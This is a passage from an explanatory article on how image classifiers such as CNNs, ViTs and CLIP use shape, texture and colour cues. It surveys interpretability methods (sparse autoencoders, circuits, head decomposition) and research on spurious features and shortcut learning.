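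That gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method infers the texture from the network's own answer. Suppose the network gives nearly all its probability to "zebra". The similarity to texture t is then approximately

value(t, zebra) / length of row t

which no longer depends on the photograph. Every picture confidently labelled "zebra" therefore gets the same texture, including one of a zebra covered in mud. A zebra that the network labels "horse" gets whichever texture goes with horses. Misclassified photographs will thus tend to count as lacking the dominant texture, and some of the gap would appear even if texture had no influence.

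To check the method against human judgement, the researchers showed ten students 200 photographs each and asked them to choose the best match from four textures, one of which was the method's output. The students chose that texture in 61% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Agreement exceeded 90% for hairy and fluffy textures but was only 13% for cobwebbed ones. For some coiled snakes, the students chose "swirly", which describes the shape of the body, while the method's output was "flecked", which fits the pattern of the scales. The method evidently detects something about surfaces, but 67 points is not a reliable estimate of how much texture matters.

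### An obelisk and a fur coat

Training separate networks to favour shape or texture shows which classes each cue can identify. In *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2020) combined the shape from one training image with the texture from another, such as a chimpanzee's shape with a lemon's texture. Using 200 of ImageNet's classes, they trained one CNN (a ResNet-18) to label these images by shape ("chimpanzee") and another ResNet-18 to label them by texture ("lemon").

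The shape-trained CNN did well on obelisks, which have a distinctive outline, and badly on fur coats, which are shaped like many other clothes. It labelled one fur coat "poncho". The texture-trained CNN did well on brain coral, which has a unique surface, and badly on trolleybuses, whose sides may carry any advertisement. It labelled the same fur coat "Egyptian cat", much as CaffeNet labelled the leopard-print sofa "jaguar".

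Li and colleagues also mapped the image regions that contributed most to each answer. For a photograph of a tabby cat, the shape-trained CNN relied mainly on the head, while the texture-trained one relied mainly on the lower body and front legs.

Restricting a network to one cue lowered its accuracy. The shape-trained CNN had the correct class among its five best guesses for 73.9% of images, compared with 88.2% after ordinary training. The comparison shows how well a network can classify images when trained to use a single cue, but not which cue an ordinary network uses for obelisks. A network that can use both cues may still rely on texture for a class that shape alone can identify.

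### Dividing a class between three cues

Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, tried to estimate how much each cue contributes to each class. They cut the object out of its background and made three reduced pictures:

- For shape, they kept the object's outline and an estimate of how far away each point was.
- For texture, they joined four greyscale patches from inside the object.
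- For colour, they split the image into waves, kept the strength of each wave and randomised its position, which destroys recognisable shapes.

Three ResNet-18 CNNs, one for each kind of picture, learned to classify the objects. Ge and colleagues then froze these networks and trained a small network to combine their output vectors. If Vₛ is the shape vector and pₖ is the final probability of class k, the contribution of shape is

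Sₛ = max(0, Σ Vₛ × ∂pₖ/∂Vₛ)

The derivative measures how much the probability would change if one entry of the vector rose slightly. Multiplying it by the entry's value and summing over all entries gives an estimate of how much the whole vector contributes to the probability of class k. The researchers did the same for texture and colour, averaged over the images in each class, and expressed the three contributions as shares.

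On a standard set of photographs of 200 bird species, colour contributed more than shape or texture overall. Ge and colleagues explain that birds have similar shapes and all have feathers, so colour distinguishes them. Here too, some species show the opposite of the average pattern.

| Bird | Colour | Texture | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky warbler | 99.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Cape May warbler | 98.5% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
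| American pipit | 20.4% | 72.7% | 6.8% |
| Eared grebe | 24.1% | 70.3% | 5.6% |
| Bewick's wren | 33.8% | 21.3% | 44.8% |
| Gadwall (a duck) | 32.2% | 24.2% | 43.6% |

The same method showed that, in a set of vehicle images, shape was most important for boats and colour for military vehicles, which were always green in that set.

A network might recognise a Kentucky warbler less well without its shape, despite the 99.2% share, because the formula sets negative contributions to zero and can leave one cue with nearly the whole share. The "colour" picture also retains some texture, because the strengths of the waves reflect how much fine and coarse pattern the image contains. The shares also depend on how the three vectors are combined. For a group of classes that Ge and colleagues chose as colourful, the colour share was 68.5% with their usual network and 95% with a simpler one, though the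 cues ranked in the same order.

Shares can also rank cues differently from reliance, the loss of accuracy when a cue is missing. In 12 classes chosen for their distinctive shapes, the shares were 47.1% for shape, 34.5% for texture and 18.4% for colour. Accuracy was 95% with all three cues, 86% without shape, 92% without texture and 89% without colour. Colour had about half the share of texture, but removing it reduced accuracy by twice as much, perhaps because the shape picture could replace more of the information from texture than from colour.

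Evidence on birds from ViTs is less direct. Wu and Maji (2022), in *How well does CLIP understand texture?*, tested CLIP on the same 200 species, mostly with ViTs as its image network. Given only scientific names, CLIP had the correct species among its ten best guesses for 24.9% of photographs. Adding 15 attributes to each name, such as a yellow belly or a striped head, raised this to 56.6%. When the word "bird" replaced the scientific name in this kind of description, the figure was 52.3%. CLIP can therefore match the described colours and patterns to photographs, but some descriptions also mentioned size or shape, and the test doesn't show which cues CLIP uses when it recognises a bird by its common name.

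### The other labels decide which cue matters

The best cue for recognising a class depends on which other classes it must be distinguished from. Ge and colleagues give the example of a zebra, which differs from a horse in its stripes and from a zebra-striped car in its shape. Li and colleagues note that a lemon is hard to tell from an orange without texture, and a lion from a tabby cat without shape. Alsallakh and colleagues note that a network needs colour to separate green snakes from other snakes.

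*Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* leaves open whether a CNN depends more on colour as the number of categories grows. The number probably matters less than how similar the categories are. Adding leopards to the labels would change what a network needs to recognise a jaguar far more than adding a hundred kinds of vehicle would.

Suppose a ViT has to distinguish jaguars from sofas and cellos, and every jaguar photograph shows the whole animal. The outline is enough to classify every picture, so blurring the coat needn't reduce accuracy. If the dataset also contains as many leopards and as many cheetahs as jaguars, and the network can't tell the three cats apart by outline, then with the coats blurred it can only guess among them and will be right a third of the time. Removing the coat pattern now lowers accuracy on the cats by two thirds, even though the jaguar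 photographs haven't changed.

Spots alone don't help with this choice, because all three cats have them. During training, images of spotted leopards lower the weight of a general spot direction in w(jaguar) and raise it in w(leopard), and images of spotted jaguars do the reverse. If spots are equally common in both classes, the two weights should stay close. A direction that responds to large rosettes with small dots inside gains weight in w(jaguar) instead. Labels for other spotted cats make the exact pattern more important than spots in general for recognising a jaguar.

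On a sofa with a spotted print, spots of any kind might raise the scores of all the spotted cats above "studio couch", and the details of the print would then determine which cat scores highest. The role of the labels could be tested by training two ViTs on the same photographs, one with separate labels for the spotted cats and one with a single label for all of them, and comparing how much accuracy each loses on jaguars when the rosettes are blurred.

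## How do these cues combine into a class inside the network?

Blurring a jaguar's rosettes can show that a ViT needs them to recognise the animal, but not where in the network they become evidence for "jaguar" or which other cues they combine with on the way. Researchers trace this by splitting the activations into interpretable parts and measuring how each part affects later ones.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

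The simplest part to examine is a neuron, one entry in an activation vector. But a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction that spans several neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) adds that neurons with a single meaning can exist in the same layer as polysemantic ones, possibly for the most important or frequent properties.

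A example with two neurons and three properties shows how superposition works. Let rosettes have the direction (1, 0), wheels (−0.5, 0.87) and piano keys (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three properties, and the second responds to wheels and keys with opposite signs. We read a property by taking the dot product of the activations with its direction and counting negative results as zero. A picture with only rosettes correctly gives 1 for rosettes and 0 for the others. With rosettes and wheels together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and both readings drop to 0.5. With all three, the activations cancel out and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works best when few properties are active at once.

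Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Järve and colleagues used to follow features through training, try to recover such directions without knowing them in advance. For an activation vector x, a common version called a TopK SAE computes

z = TopK(W(enc)(x − b))

x̂ = W(dec)z + b

where W(enc), W(dec) and b are learned. The vector z has one entry for each feature, and there are usually many more features than neurons. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W(dec) is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a copy of x built from b and at most k directions. Training makes the copy accurate by reducing the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

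Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use a version that replaces TopK with a function that sets negative values to zero. It limits the number of active features through an added penalty:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

A larger λ produces fewer active features and a less accurate copy. Their SAE for a CLIP ViT-B/16 has 24,576 features, 32 for each of the 768 neurons.

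Neither loss mentions meaning. A feature gets a name such as "blue feathers" only afterwards, when someone examines the images that activate it most.

Stevens and colleagues test such names by changing a feature and observing the effect. They keep the SAE's error, e = x − x̂, and add it back after the change. If feature i has direction dᵢ and its activation changes from zᵢ to zᵢ′, the new activation vector is

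x′ = x + (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ

The edit therefore moves the activations along one direction and preserves everything else, including what the SAE did not reproduce. When the researchers suppressed "blue feathers" in a picture of a blue jay, a bird classifier built on CLIP changed its answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. This is direct evidence that a ViT-based classifier used colour to choose between two species. However, the researchers found the feature by exploring images by hand, and they report examples without measuring how often such edits work.

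### From colours and lines to objects

The largest survey of such features, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, covers a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. The researchers trained SAEs on each layer and first checked whether SAE features were easier to interpret than neurons. They rated 640 visualisations per layer, drawn at random from both, without knowing which was which. "Yes" scored 1, "maybe" 0.5 and "no" 0. Sixteen students without specialist knowledge of the field also gave ratings.

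In every layer, both groups found features much easier to interpret than neurons. Features in the middle layers were harder to interpret than early or late ones because some represented abstractions such as the space between two objects or a vanishing point. The visualisations showed individual patches as well as whole images. This matters most in early layers, where a feature may respond in only one patch and the full image gives little indication why.

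The researchers then labelled 200 features in each layer of each network, about 6,600 in all, and cross-checked the labels. The categories included colour, line, texture, shape, position, background and object. "Texture" meant a repeating texture or pattern, and "object" included parts such as a dog's nose.

Colours and lines were prominent in the early layers, while objects and other meaningful categories became more common in later ones. One feature in layer 5 responded to the foreheads of various animals despite differences in appearance. CLIP and DINOv2 showed a similar progression, so it doesn't depend on training with class labels. (It describes the order of the layers, which need not match the order in which the network learns the features.)

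The early layers also contain features for some components of shape. The researchers gave the supervised ViT artificial images of curves at different angles and found features that each responded most strongly to one angle and together covered the full range. Other features responded to particular rows, columns or patches, and together covered the whole grid.

Similar progressions can still lead to different late features. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that responded to crashed cars, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. The closest DINOv2 feature they found didn't respond reliably to all three, and DINOv2 seemed to represent them through separate visual patterns, such as crumpled metal. Training on captions may therefore help CLIP group images that have little texture or colour in common. But the comparison rests on a few hand-picked features, and the SAE may have missed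 a more general DINOv2 feature.

### Tracing a class back through the layers

A list of features doesn't show which ones contribute to a class. The residual replacement model connects them by describing the residual stream at each layer as a set of SAE features, plus an error term for whatever the SAE missed. It averages each feature's activation over all positions, which makes the result much simpler but discards where each feature was active.

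The model then estimates how much a feature u contributes to a class through a feature d in the next layer:

I(u → d) = ∂m/∂d × ∂d/∂u × (u − u′)

Here m is the logit of the target class minus the mean logit of all classes, and u′ is the median activation of u across the dataset. Suppose u is 3 units above its median. If raising u by one unit raises d by 0.4, and raising d by one unit raises m by 0.5, the contribution is 0.5 × 0.4 × 3 = 0.6.

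This is an approximation because it assumes the effects stay proportional as u changes. Gradients in ViTs are also noisy, so the researchers correct them by removing or rescaling some of the paths they flow through.

To find a circuit, the method starts at the last layer and keeps the k features that matter most for the class. In the layer before, it keeps the k features with the largest total contribution to those already chosen, and it repeats this step back to the first layer. It excludes features that affect much of the network but contribute little to the chosen features.

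#### Does the circuit account for the answer?

The researchers measure how much of the class score a circuit preserves. If C is the circuit, G the full model and ∅ an empty circuit, then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

For example, if the score is 2 with the empty circuit, 10 with the full model and 8 with the chosen circuit, faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 75%.

The result depends on how many features the circuit contains, so the researchers tested a range of circuit sizes, limited each result to between 0 and 1, and calculated the area under the curve. They did this for 1,500 randomly chosen ImageNet validation images.

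| Parts of the circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Neurons, full method | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Features, full method without gradient correction | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Features, full method | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Features did much better than neurons under the same method, which supports the claim that features are better units for describing the network. But the 94.1% figure summarises circuits of many sizes, up to one containing all the features, so it doesn't measure how much of an answer the small circuits in the study's diagrams account for.

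A circuit may also preserve the score without reflecting how its features affect one another. To test this, the researchers removed the chosen features in one layer and measured how much the chosen features in later layers fell. The supervised ViT's circuits scored 54.5% on this test, compared with 35.6% for random circuits, so the evidence for the connections between features is weaker than the faithfulness score suggests.

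### How green and round become "Granny Smith"

The study's main example is a circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, made up of three features per layer in the supervised ViT. In layers 0 to 5, the main features respond to green. Features for round shapes appear by layer 6, and by layer 8 they respond to round fruits. A feature that responds only to Granny Smiths appears in layer 9 and continues to the last layer in the circuit, where it contributes the most to the class.

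The researchers also compared feature directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In every layer of the circuit, the feature most similar to one in the previous layer was also part of the circuit, so much of the circuit seems to carry existing information forward. Between layers 3 and 4, however, two features appeared to combine. Their similarities to the new feature were 0.44 and 0.48 separately, but 0.62 together.

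The step to layer 9 is less clear. The error term appears to play a significant role there, so part of what produces the Granny Smith feature lies outside the features the SAE found. The circuit shows that green and round features contribute, but doesn't fully explain how they combine into a feature for a particular kind of apple.

Circuits for other images contain different mixtures of cues:

| Class and network | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
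|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat, supervised ViT | Fur texture, whiskers | Whiskers | Eye, face, stripes, fur |
| Teapot, supervised ViT | Greyish tone, bright reflections | Overall shape | Handle, body |
| Goose, DINOv2 | White, grey, edges | Eye | Neck, cheek, body, beak |
| Tennis ball, CLIP | Background, ball texture | Edges, round object | Ball, stripes |

The tabby cat is the closest of these to a jaguar. Whiskers and an eye contribute to a feature for a cat's face in layer 9. Features for stripes and animal fur in that layer then help produce a tabby feature in layer 10. A jaguar circuit might contain rosettes instead of stripes, though the study doesn't show one. Cues that aren't part of the object can contribute in the same way, as graffiti does in the circuit for "freight car".

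One image can't represent a whole class. When the researchers compared larger circuits for images of the same class, the circuits shared more features in the later layers. The network might therefore start from different evidence in two jaguar photographs, such as a patterned flank in one and a face in the other, before activating similar late features.

A circuit also doesn't show how much a network relies on a cue. The study's description of CLIP's tennis-ball circuit doesn't mention colour, whereas Alsallakh and colleagues' CNN lost 58 percentage points on tennis balls in greyscale. The networks may differ, but the methods also measure different things. The circuit shows what contributed most to the answer for one photograph, while the greyscale test measures how often answers fail without colour.

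The choice of m also matters, because the study compares the jaguar logit with the mean of all classes. A cat's face could therefore contribute more to m than the rosettes do, even if it raises the leopard logit as much as the jaguar logit. To find out how a ViT separates the two cats, researchers would need a circuit for the difference between the jaguar and leopard logits.

### Do attention heads specialise in particular cues?

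SAE features divide up the contents of the residual stream. Another approach divides up the final representation according to which part of the network wrote each piece. Every attention head and MLP adds a vector to the stream, so the class token's final vector y is approximately

y = c₀ + Σ c(MLP, l) + Σ c(l, h, t)

where c₀ is the starting vector, l is the layer, h the head and t the position from which the head took information. (The final normalisation also rescales each contribution.) Since a logit is a weighted sum of the entries of y, a head's direct contribution to the jaguar logit is

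w(jaguar) · Σ c(l, h, t)

with the sum running over positions. For example, a head that adds 1.2 to "jaguar" and 0.9 to "leopard" moves the choice towards "jaguar" by 0.3.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) used this approach on CLIP in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. CLIP places images and texts in the same space, so they could search for the descriptions that best matched the variation in each head's output. Some heads are still hard to summarise. One in layer 20 of a large CLIP model matched "a bowl", "a bottle" and "a laptop", but also "nostalgic pathways".

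*Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) extends the labelling to six CLIP models. The researchers named the common property of five heads by hand and had ChatGPT use these examples to name the rest. When they scored how entangled the heads' properties were, the two large models scored 0.34 and 0.36, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 for the four Base models, so specialisation may be clearer in larger networks. However, the labels depend on the available descriptions and the language model.

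#### Beyond CLIP

Most ViTs have no text network to supply descriptions. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) therefore learned a linear map from each component's output to CLIP's space. They trained the maps so that the mapped outputs together resembled CLIP's representation of the same image. They also penalised maps that changed lengths and angles, because this could make a minor property of a component look like its main one.

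They checked the maps on DeiT by also describing each component with DeiT's own class vectors. On average, only 18.5% of the top ten descriptions matched exactly, compared with 8% when all components shared one map. Descriptions that don't match exactly can still be reasonable, but the text labels are evidently a rough guide.

The researchers used a set of phrases for each cue to score how strongly a component represents it. The phrases for "pattern" included spotted, striped, polka-dot, plain and checkered, and those for "shape" included circles, triangles, rectangles and octagons. The researchers then measured how closely the component's output followed the whole network's output along the directions defined by those phrases.

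They found that one component could represent several cues, and several components could represent the same cue. In Swin and in MaxViT, which combines attention with convolution, individual components responded only weakly to the cues, but groups of components represented them well.

The researchers compared their rankings with another measure of how well each component matched images to phrases. For colour, texture, pattern and shape, the rank correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.87 across five networks. These correlations are fairly high, but both measures use the same maps to CLIP's space, so an error in the maps could affect both.

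Image searches provide evidence that relies less on CLIP. The researchers selected components with a high score for one cue and lower scores for others, added up their outputs and searched for images with similar totals. They used CLIP's space to choose the components but the ViT's own space to compare the images. For a leopard-print handbag, a search with the "pattern" components returned leopards, while one with the "fabric" components returned other glossy bags.

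This is close to the sofa problem. Part of a ViT's representation can link a printed object to a spotted cat, while another part links it to other objects made of similar material. The example doesn't show which part would determine the label. The researchers also adjusted the number of components for each image.

The decomposition also measures only direct contributions. An early head may extract colour that a later MLP uses to recognise a fruit, but the method attributes the MLP's output to the MLP alone. This explains how early layers can contribute little directly to the final vector even though green features appear early in the Granny Smith circuit.

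Balasubramanian and colleagues replaced the contributions of successive layers with their averages, starting from the last layer. CLIP and DINOv2 soon lost all accuracy. The accuracy of networks trained on ImageNet, including DeiT and DINO, fell gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers had been treated this way. In these ImageNet networks, many layers seem to add useful information to the final vector, which makes it harder to trace a cue to one place.

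### Following the connections between components

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) builds circuits from the connections between a network's components. Each connection, or edge, carries the output of one component to the input of a later one. The circuits therefore show how information travels between attention heads and MLPs, which can't be seen from a feature's label or a head's contribution.

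They use pairs of images. The original contains the object, while an altered copy has the object removed and the hole filled with plausible background. If rᵤ is the output of component u, the input to a later component is

Σ [iₑ rᵤ(original) + (1 − iₑ) rᵤ(altered)]

with iₑ equal to 1 for an edge in the circuit and 0 for any other. The researchers test edges one by one and discard those that barely affect the difference in logits between the target class and its competitors. To keep this manageable, they treat all the heads in an attention block as one receiver, though each still sends its own output.

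For the supervised ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges kept almost perfect accuracy on the target class. The best competing method needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. The researchers tested each circuit on images of its own class, so a circuit that predicted "jaguar" too often could also score well. However, combined circuits could distinguish two classes, which suggests that the circuits contain more than a general bias towards one class.

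Circuits for related classes shared more edges. In OpenCLIP, the circuits for the two corgi breeds overlapped more with each other than with those for unrelated objects, and the revolver circuit overlapped most with those for other weapons. Overlap was measured by Jaccard similarity, the number of shared edges divided by the total number of distinct edges in the two circuits. Two circuits of 100 edges with 80 in common would have a similarity of 80/120, or about 0.67.

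Repeated searches for the same class scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so an edge missing from one circuit may appear in another. Żukowska and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, meaning that several overlapping routes can produce the same answer. A single circuit therefore shouldn't count as the definitive mechanism for recognising a jaguar.

Both images in a pair have the same background, so edges that carry only background information hardly change between them. The method therefore tends to leave those edges out of the circuit, even though the background information still reaches the classifier. If foliage helps a ViT recognise jaguars, its circuit may contain little trace of the foliage. We also cannot tell from the edges alone whether they carry colour, texture or shape.

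### Where a feature responds and why

Attention brings in information from elsewhere in the image, so the patches where an SAE feature is most active can be a misleading guide to what it represents, though features are usually labelled from those patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP feature they call "Despair". In one image, it is most active on a patch of floor, but the evidence comes from spilled pills and a frowning face.

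CaFE traces a feature's activation back through the sparse autoencoder (SAE) and the Vision Transformer (ViT) to find the input patches that contributed most. In tests, adding patches to a blank image in order of their estimated contribution restored the feature's activation more effectively than adding the patches where the feature was most active.

They also examined the first 100 features in each layer of a CLIP ViT-L/14. Features whose active patches didn't match the evidence were rare before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, where they made up about 14%. The true proportion is uncertain because the sample was small and the researchers judged the matches by eye. The first 100 features may also be unusually general, because they came from a Matryoshka SAE, which trains its first features to reconstruct as much as possible without the others.

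Early colour and texture labels are therefore probably less vulnerable to this problem than late labels such as "cat's face". A late feature that is most active on a jaguar's flank might respond to the rosettes alone, or only when a cat's head appears elsewhere in the photograph. In the second case, a spotted sofa would not activate it.

In another approach, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) gives a vision network a blank white image, activates one feature and has a language model describe the result. This method doesn't use the images that activate a feature most strongly, so a rosette feature couldn't be labelled "foliage" just because those images showed forests. However, the label would depend on how the language model interprets an unusual internal state.

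Checking labels against known answers is also difficult. Researchers can control every property of an artificial scene, but *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes that such scenes lack the visual richness of photographs. In the survey of 6,600 features, people decided whether a feature belonged under "texture" or "object", and the researchers acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. For example, a feature for stripes on fur could plausibly fit either category.

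Even a correctly labelled circuit may omit how the parts fit together. The residual replacement model averages over positions and represents attention and MLPs only through their gradients. Its circuit diagrams can therefore show that a cat's eye and whiskers contribute to a face without showing how the network detects that they are in the right places. Cross-layer transcoders, used on language models, instead replace the MLPs with interpretable features.

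This omission probably matters more for some networks than for others. Doshi and colleagues restricted long-range attention in both DINOv2 and the supervised ViT-B/16, and found that the supervised ViT depended on it less. A circuit without locations may therefore be a reasonable summary of how the supervised ViT recognises an apple, but it could miss much of how DINOv2 recognises an animal from the arrangement of its parts.

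## Which visual biases does the task need, and which do harm?

Graffiti can contribute to a ViT's answer "freight car" just as whiskers contribute to "tabby cat". Both cues raise the correct logit, and nothing in the circuit marks one of them as a mistake. To decide whether a bias is needed or harmful, we have to compare the cue with the object, with the other cues and with the pictures the network will meet later. Four criteria are plausible:

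- The cue belongs to the object.
- It adds information that the other cues lack.
- Its link to the class holds in new settings.
- Relying on it costs little when it fails.

They can disagree about a single cue, and each has weaknesses of its own.

### Does the cue belong to the object?

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) call a feature "core" if it is always part of the object's definition, and "spurious" if it tends to appear with the object but is not part of it. For example, fingers are a spurious feature in pictures of a "band aid".

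To find both kinds in ImageNet, they used a ResNet-50 CNN trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input, because the features of such networks are easier for people to interpret. For each class, they multiplied each feature's average activation by its weight in the class's logit and kept the five with the highest products. Crowd workers looked at the images that activated each feature most and judged whether it responded to the main object, a separate object or the background.

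The workers judged 160 of 1,160 features across 232 classes to be spurious, including all five features for each of "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the survey to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious features out of 5,000, in 357 classes.

Singla and Feizi next tested how much ordinary CNNs depend on each kind. They added random noise z to the part of the picture where a feature was active, using a mask m with values between 0 and 1:

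x′ = x + σ(z · m)

A network that recognised objects by their own properties should lose more accuracy from noise on core regions, such as a bird's head, than from noise on spurious regions, such as the water around it. The four CNNs tested lost about the same amount from both. For the class "drake", a male duck, ResNet-50 was 95.4% accurate without noise. Its accuracy fell by at least 41.5% when noise covered any of the spurious regions, but by at most 4.6% when it covered a core region.

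But noise adds fine grain as well as removing a cue, and the grain may change the look of smooth water more than that of feathers. Singla and Feizi did repeat the test with similar amounts of noise on both kinds of region, and the trends were similar.

It can be hard to tell whether a cue belongs to a class. In one picture, a feature was active over both a cougar and some wires. The researchers had to alter the picture to amplify the feature before they could tell that it responded to the wires. Cues that do belong to a class also aren't always visible. A black jaguar's rosettes are barely visible, and a jaguar facing the camera may show few of them.

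Whether a feature belongs to an object is also a poor guide to whether it helps classify that object. Fur belongs to a jaguar but can't distinguish it from a leopard, and the jaguar's own coat pattern misleads the model when it is printed on a sofa.

### Does it add information that the other cues lack?

Conditional mutual information measures what one cue contributes on top of the rest. If Y is the class, X the cue and Z the other cues, then

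I(Y; X | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | Z, X)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The formula takes the uncertainty about the class that remains when we know the other cues and subtracts the uncertainty that remains when we also know this cue. A result of zero means that this cue adds no information about the class beyond what the other cues give.

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of jaguar and leopard pictures, and the animals' outlines are identical. Knowing the outline leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species. If rosettes with small dots inside are visible in 90% of the jaguar pictures and 10% of the leopard pictures, knowing whether they are visible reduces the uncertainty to 0.469 bits, so they provide 0.531 bits of information. If both species are equally tawny, coat colour provides no information.

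If sofas replace the leopards, the outline alone is enough to classify every image, and the rosettes add no further information. This criterion, like reliance, therefore depends on the other labels in the task.

A spurious cue can pass this test. Suppose that 80% of the jaguar pictures and 20% of the leopard pictures show forest, independently of the coat pattern within each species. Using the forest as well as the rosettes lowers the uncertainty about the species from 0.469 to 0.364 bits. The forest wouldn't change the best guess for any picture, because the rosettes outweigh it whenever the two disagree. But it makes the predicted probabilities more accurate on average, which lowers the cross-entropy loss. Training can therefore lead the model to use the forest even if accuracy stays the same.

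The measure misses the importance of cues that always occur together. If every rosette had a dot inside and dots never appeared elsewhere, neither cue would add information once we knew the other, but we couldn't tell the two cats apart if we lost both.

### Does its link to the class hold in new settings?

The forest's weakness appears when the pictures come from somewhere else. A cue is stable if the probability of the class, given the cue, is the same in every environment e:

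P(class | cue, e) = P(class | cue, e′)

Among pictures that show the cue, the share that belongs to the class should be the same wherever the pictures were taken. In the invented dataset, 80% of the forest pictures show jaguars. If another collection has most of its leopards in forest and most of its jaguars on riverbanks, that share could drop to 20%. If blur then hid the coats, a network that used the forest instead would be right on 20% of the forest pictures rather than 80%.

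Taken literally, this test is too strict. Suppose a new collection has nine leopards for every jaguar, and both animals look as they did before. The share of jaguars among pictures with dotted rosettes falls from 90% to 50% because jaguars are rarer, although the cue is still nine times as common among jaguars as among leopards. It makes sense to correct for class frequency before calling a cue unstable.

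Even after that correction, a cue may stay reliable under one kind of change and fail under another. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, showed this for what they call frequency shortcuts. Any picture is a sum of waves, with low frequencies carrying broad changes in brightness and high frequencies carrying fine detail. For each ImageNet class, the researchers searched for a small set of frequencies from which a network could still recognise the class. The search had six stages, each keeping 60% of the frequency blocks left by the previous stage, so the final set held about 5% of the spectrum (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047).

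They counted a class as having a shortcut if the network recognised more than a chosen share of its pictures from those frequencies alone. Most of these shortcuts corresponded to textures. All four networks they tested had shortcuts, including a ViT-B and CCT, which combines a Transformer with convolution.

The researchers then compared classes with and without shortcuts on several test sets.

| Test pictures | Classes with shortcuts, compared with the others |
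|---|---|
| New photographs collected like the originals (ImageNet-v2) | Better |
| Noise, blur and weather effects (ImageNet-C) | Better |
| Small malicious changes to the pixels | Better |
| Hand-drawn sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | About the same |
| Cartoons, paintings and toys (ImageNet-R) | Worse |

Classes with shortcuts might be easier, which could explain the first three rows but not the last. Among the 200 classes in ImageNet-R, those with shortcuts did better on ordinary photographs but worse on ImageNet-R's pictures, which lack the usual textures.

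The strongest case was "window screen". ResNet-18, a small CNN, recognised 66% of the ordinary pictures and 94% of the filtered ones, and the ViT behaved similarly. These figures count only pictures of window screens, so a network might still give that label to almost anything passed through that filter.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a shortcut can help as long as the network also learns harder features. CCT had the most shortcuts of the four networks, but it scored 57.73% on the corrupted pictures, while ResNet-50 scored 48.85%. The two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet (80.57% and 80.1%). Because the networks differ in design as well as in shortcuts, this comparison supports the conclusion but doesn't prove it.

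### What does it cost when the cue fails?

A cue can fail in two directions. It may be present without the object, or the object may appear without it.

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues call a feature harmful if it triggers a class on its own, without the class's object. They found 322 such features in 230 ImageNet classes and confirmed examples with real photographs. In photographs without the object, several CNNs labelled graffiti "freight car" and bird feeders "hummingbird". Some of the feeders had bees on them, and the label was still "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. A feeder was fully visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird training pictures.

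Ordinary test accuracy may not reveal a cue like this, because the standard test set contains few feeders without birds. A cue that two classes share causes more visible errors. Water jets appear more often with fireboats than with fountains in the training data, and the networks misclassified many fountains as fireboats.

Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 cue-only photographs for each of 100 features. To score a network, they compared the probability it gave the class on these photographs with the probability it gave on real examples of the class. The score is the chance that a randomly drawn real example gets a higher probability than a cue-only photograph, so a network that ignored the cue should score close to 1.

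| Network | Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L (CNN) | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L (CNN) | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Two billion captioned pictures | 88.2% | 0.912 |

The ViT-B trained only on ImageNet gave the photograph without the object the higher probability in 15% of comparisons. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k reduced that to about 8%. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that ImageNet-21k has separate labels for some of the cues, including bird feeders and flags, so a network can learn to treat a feeder as a separate class.

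The ViT's lead over the CNN is less informative. The researchers kept only photographs that at least two of four CNNs had misclassified, and one of those was a smaller ConvNeXt, so the selection works against CNNs. (They also propose a fix that needs no retraining.)

For objects without their usual cue, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, tested multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures. They divided pictures into four groups, with and without the object and with and without the cue, and measured two gaps:

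recognition gap = P(yes | object, cue) − P(yes | object, no cue)

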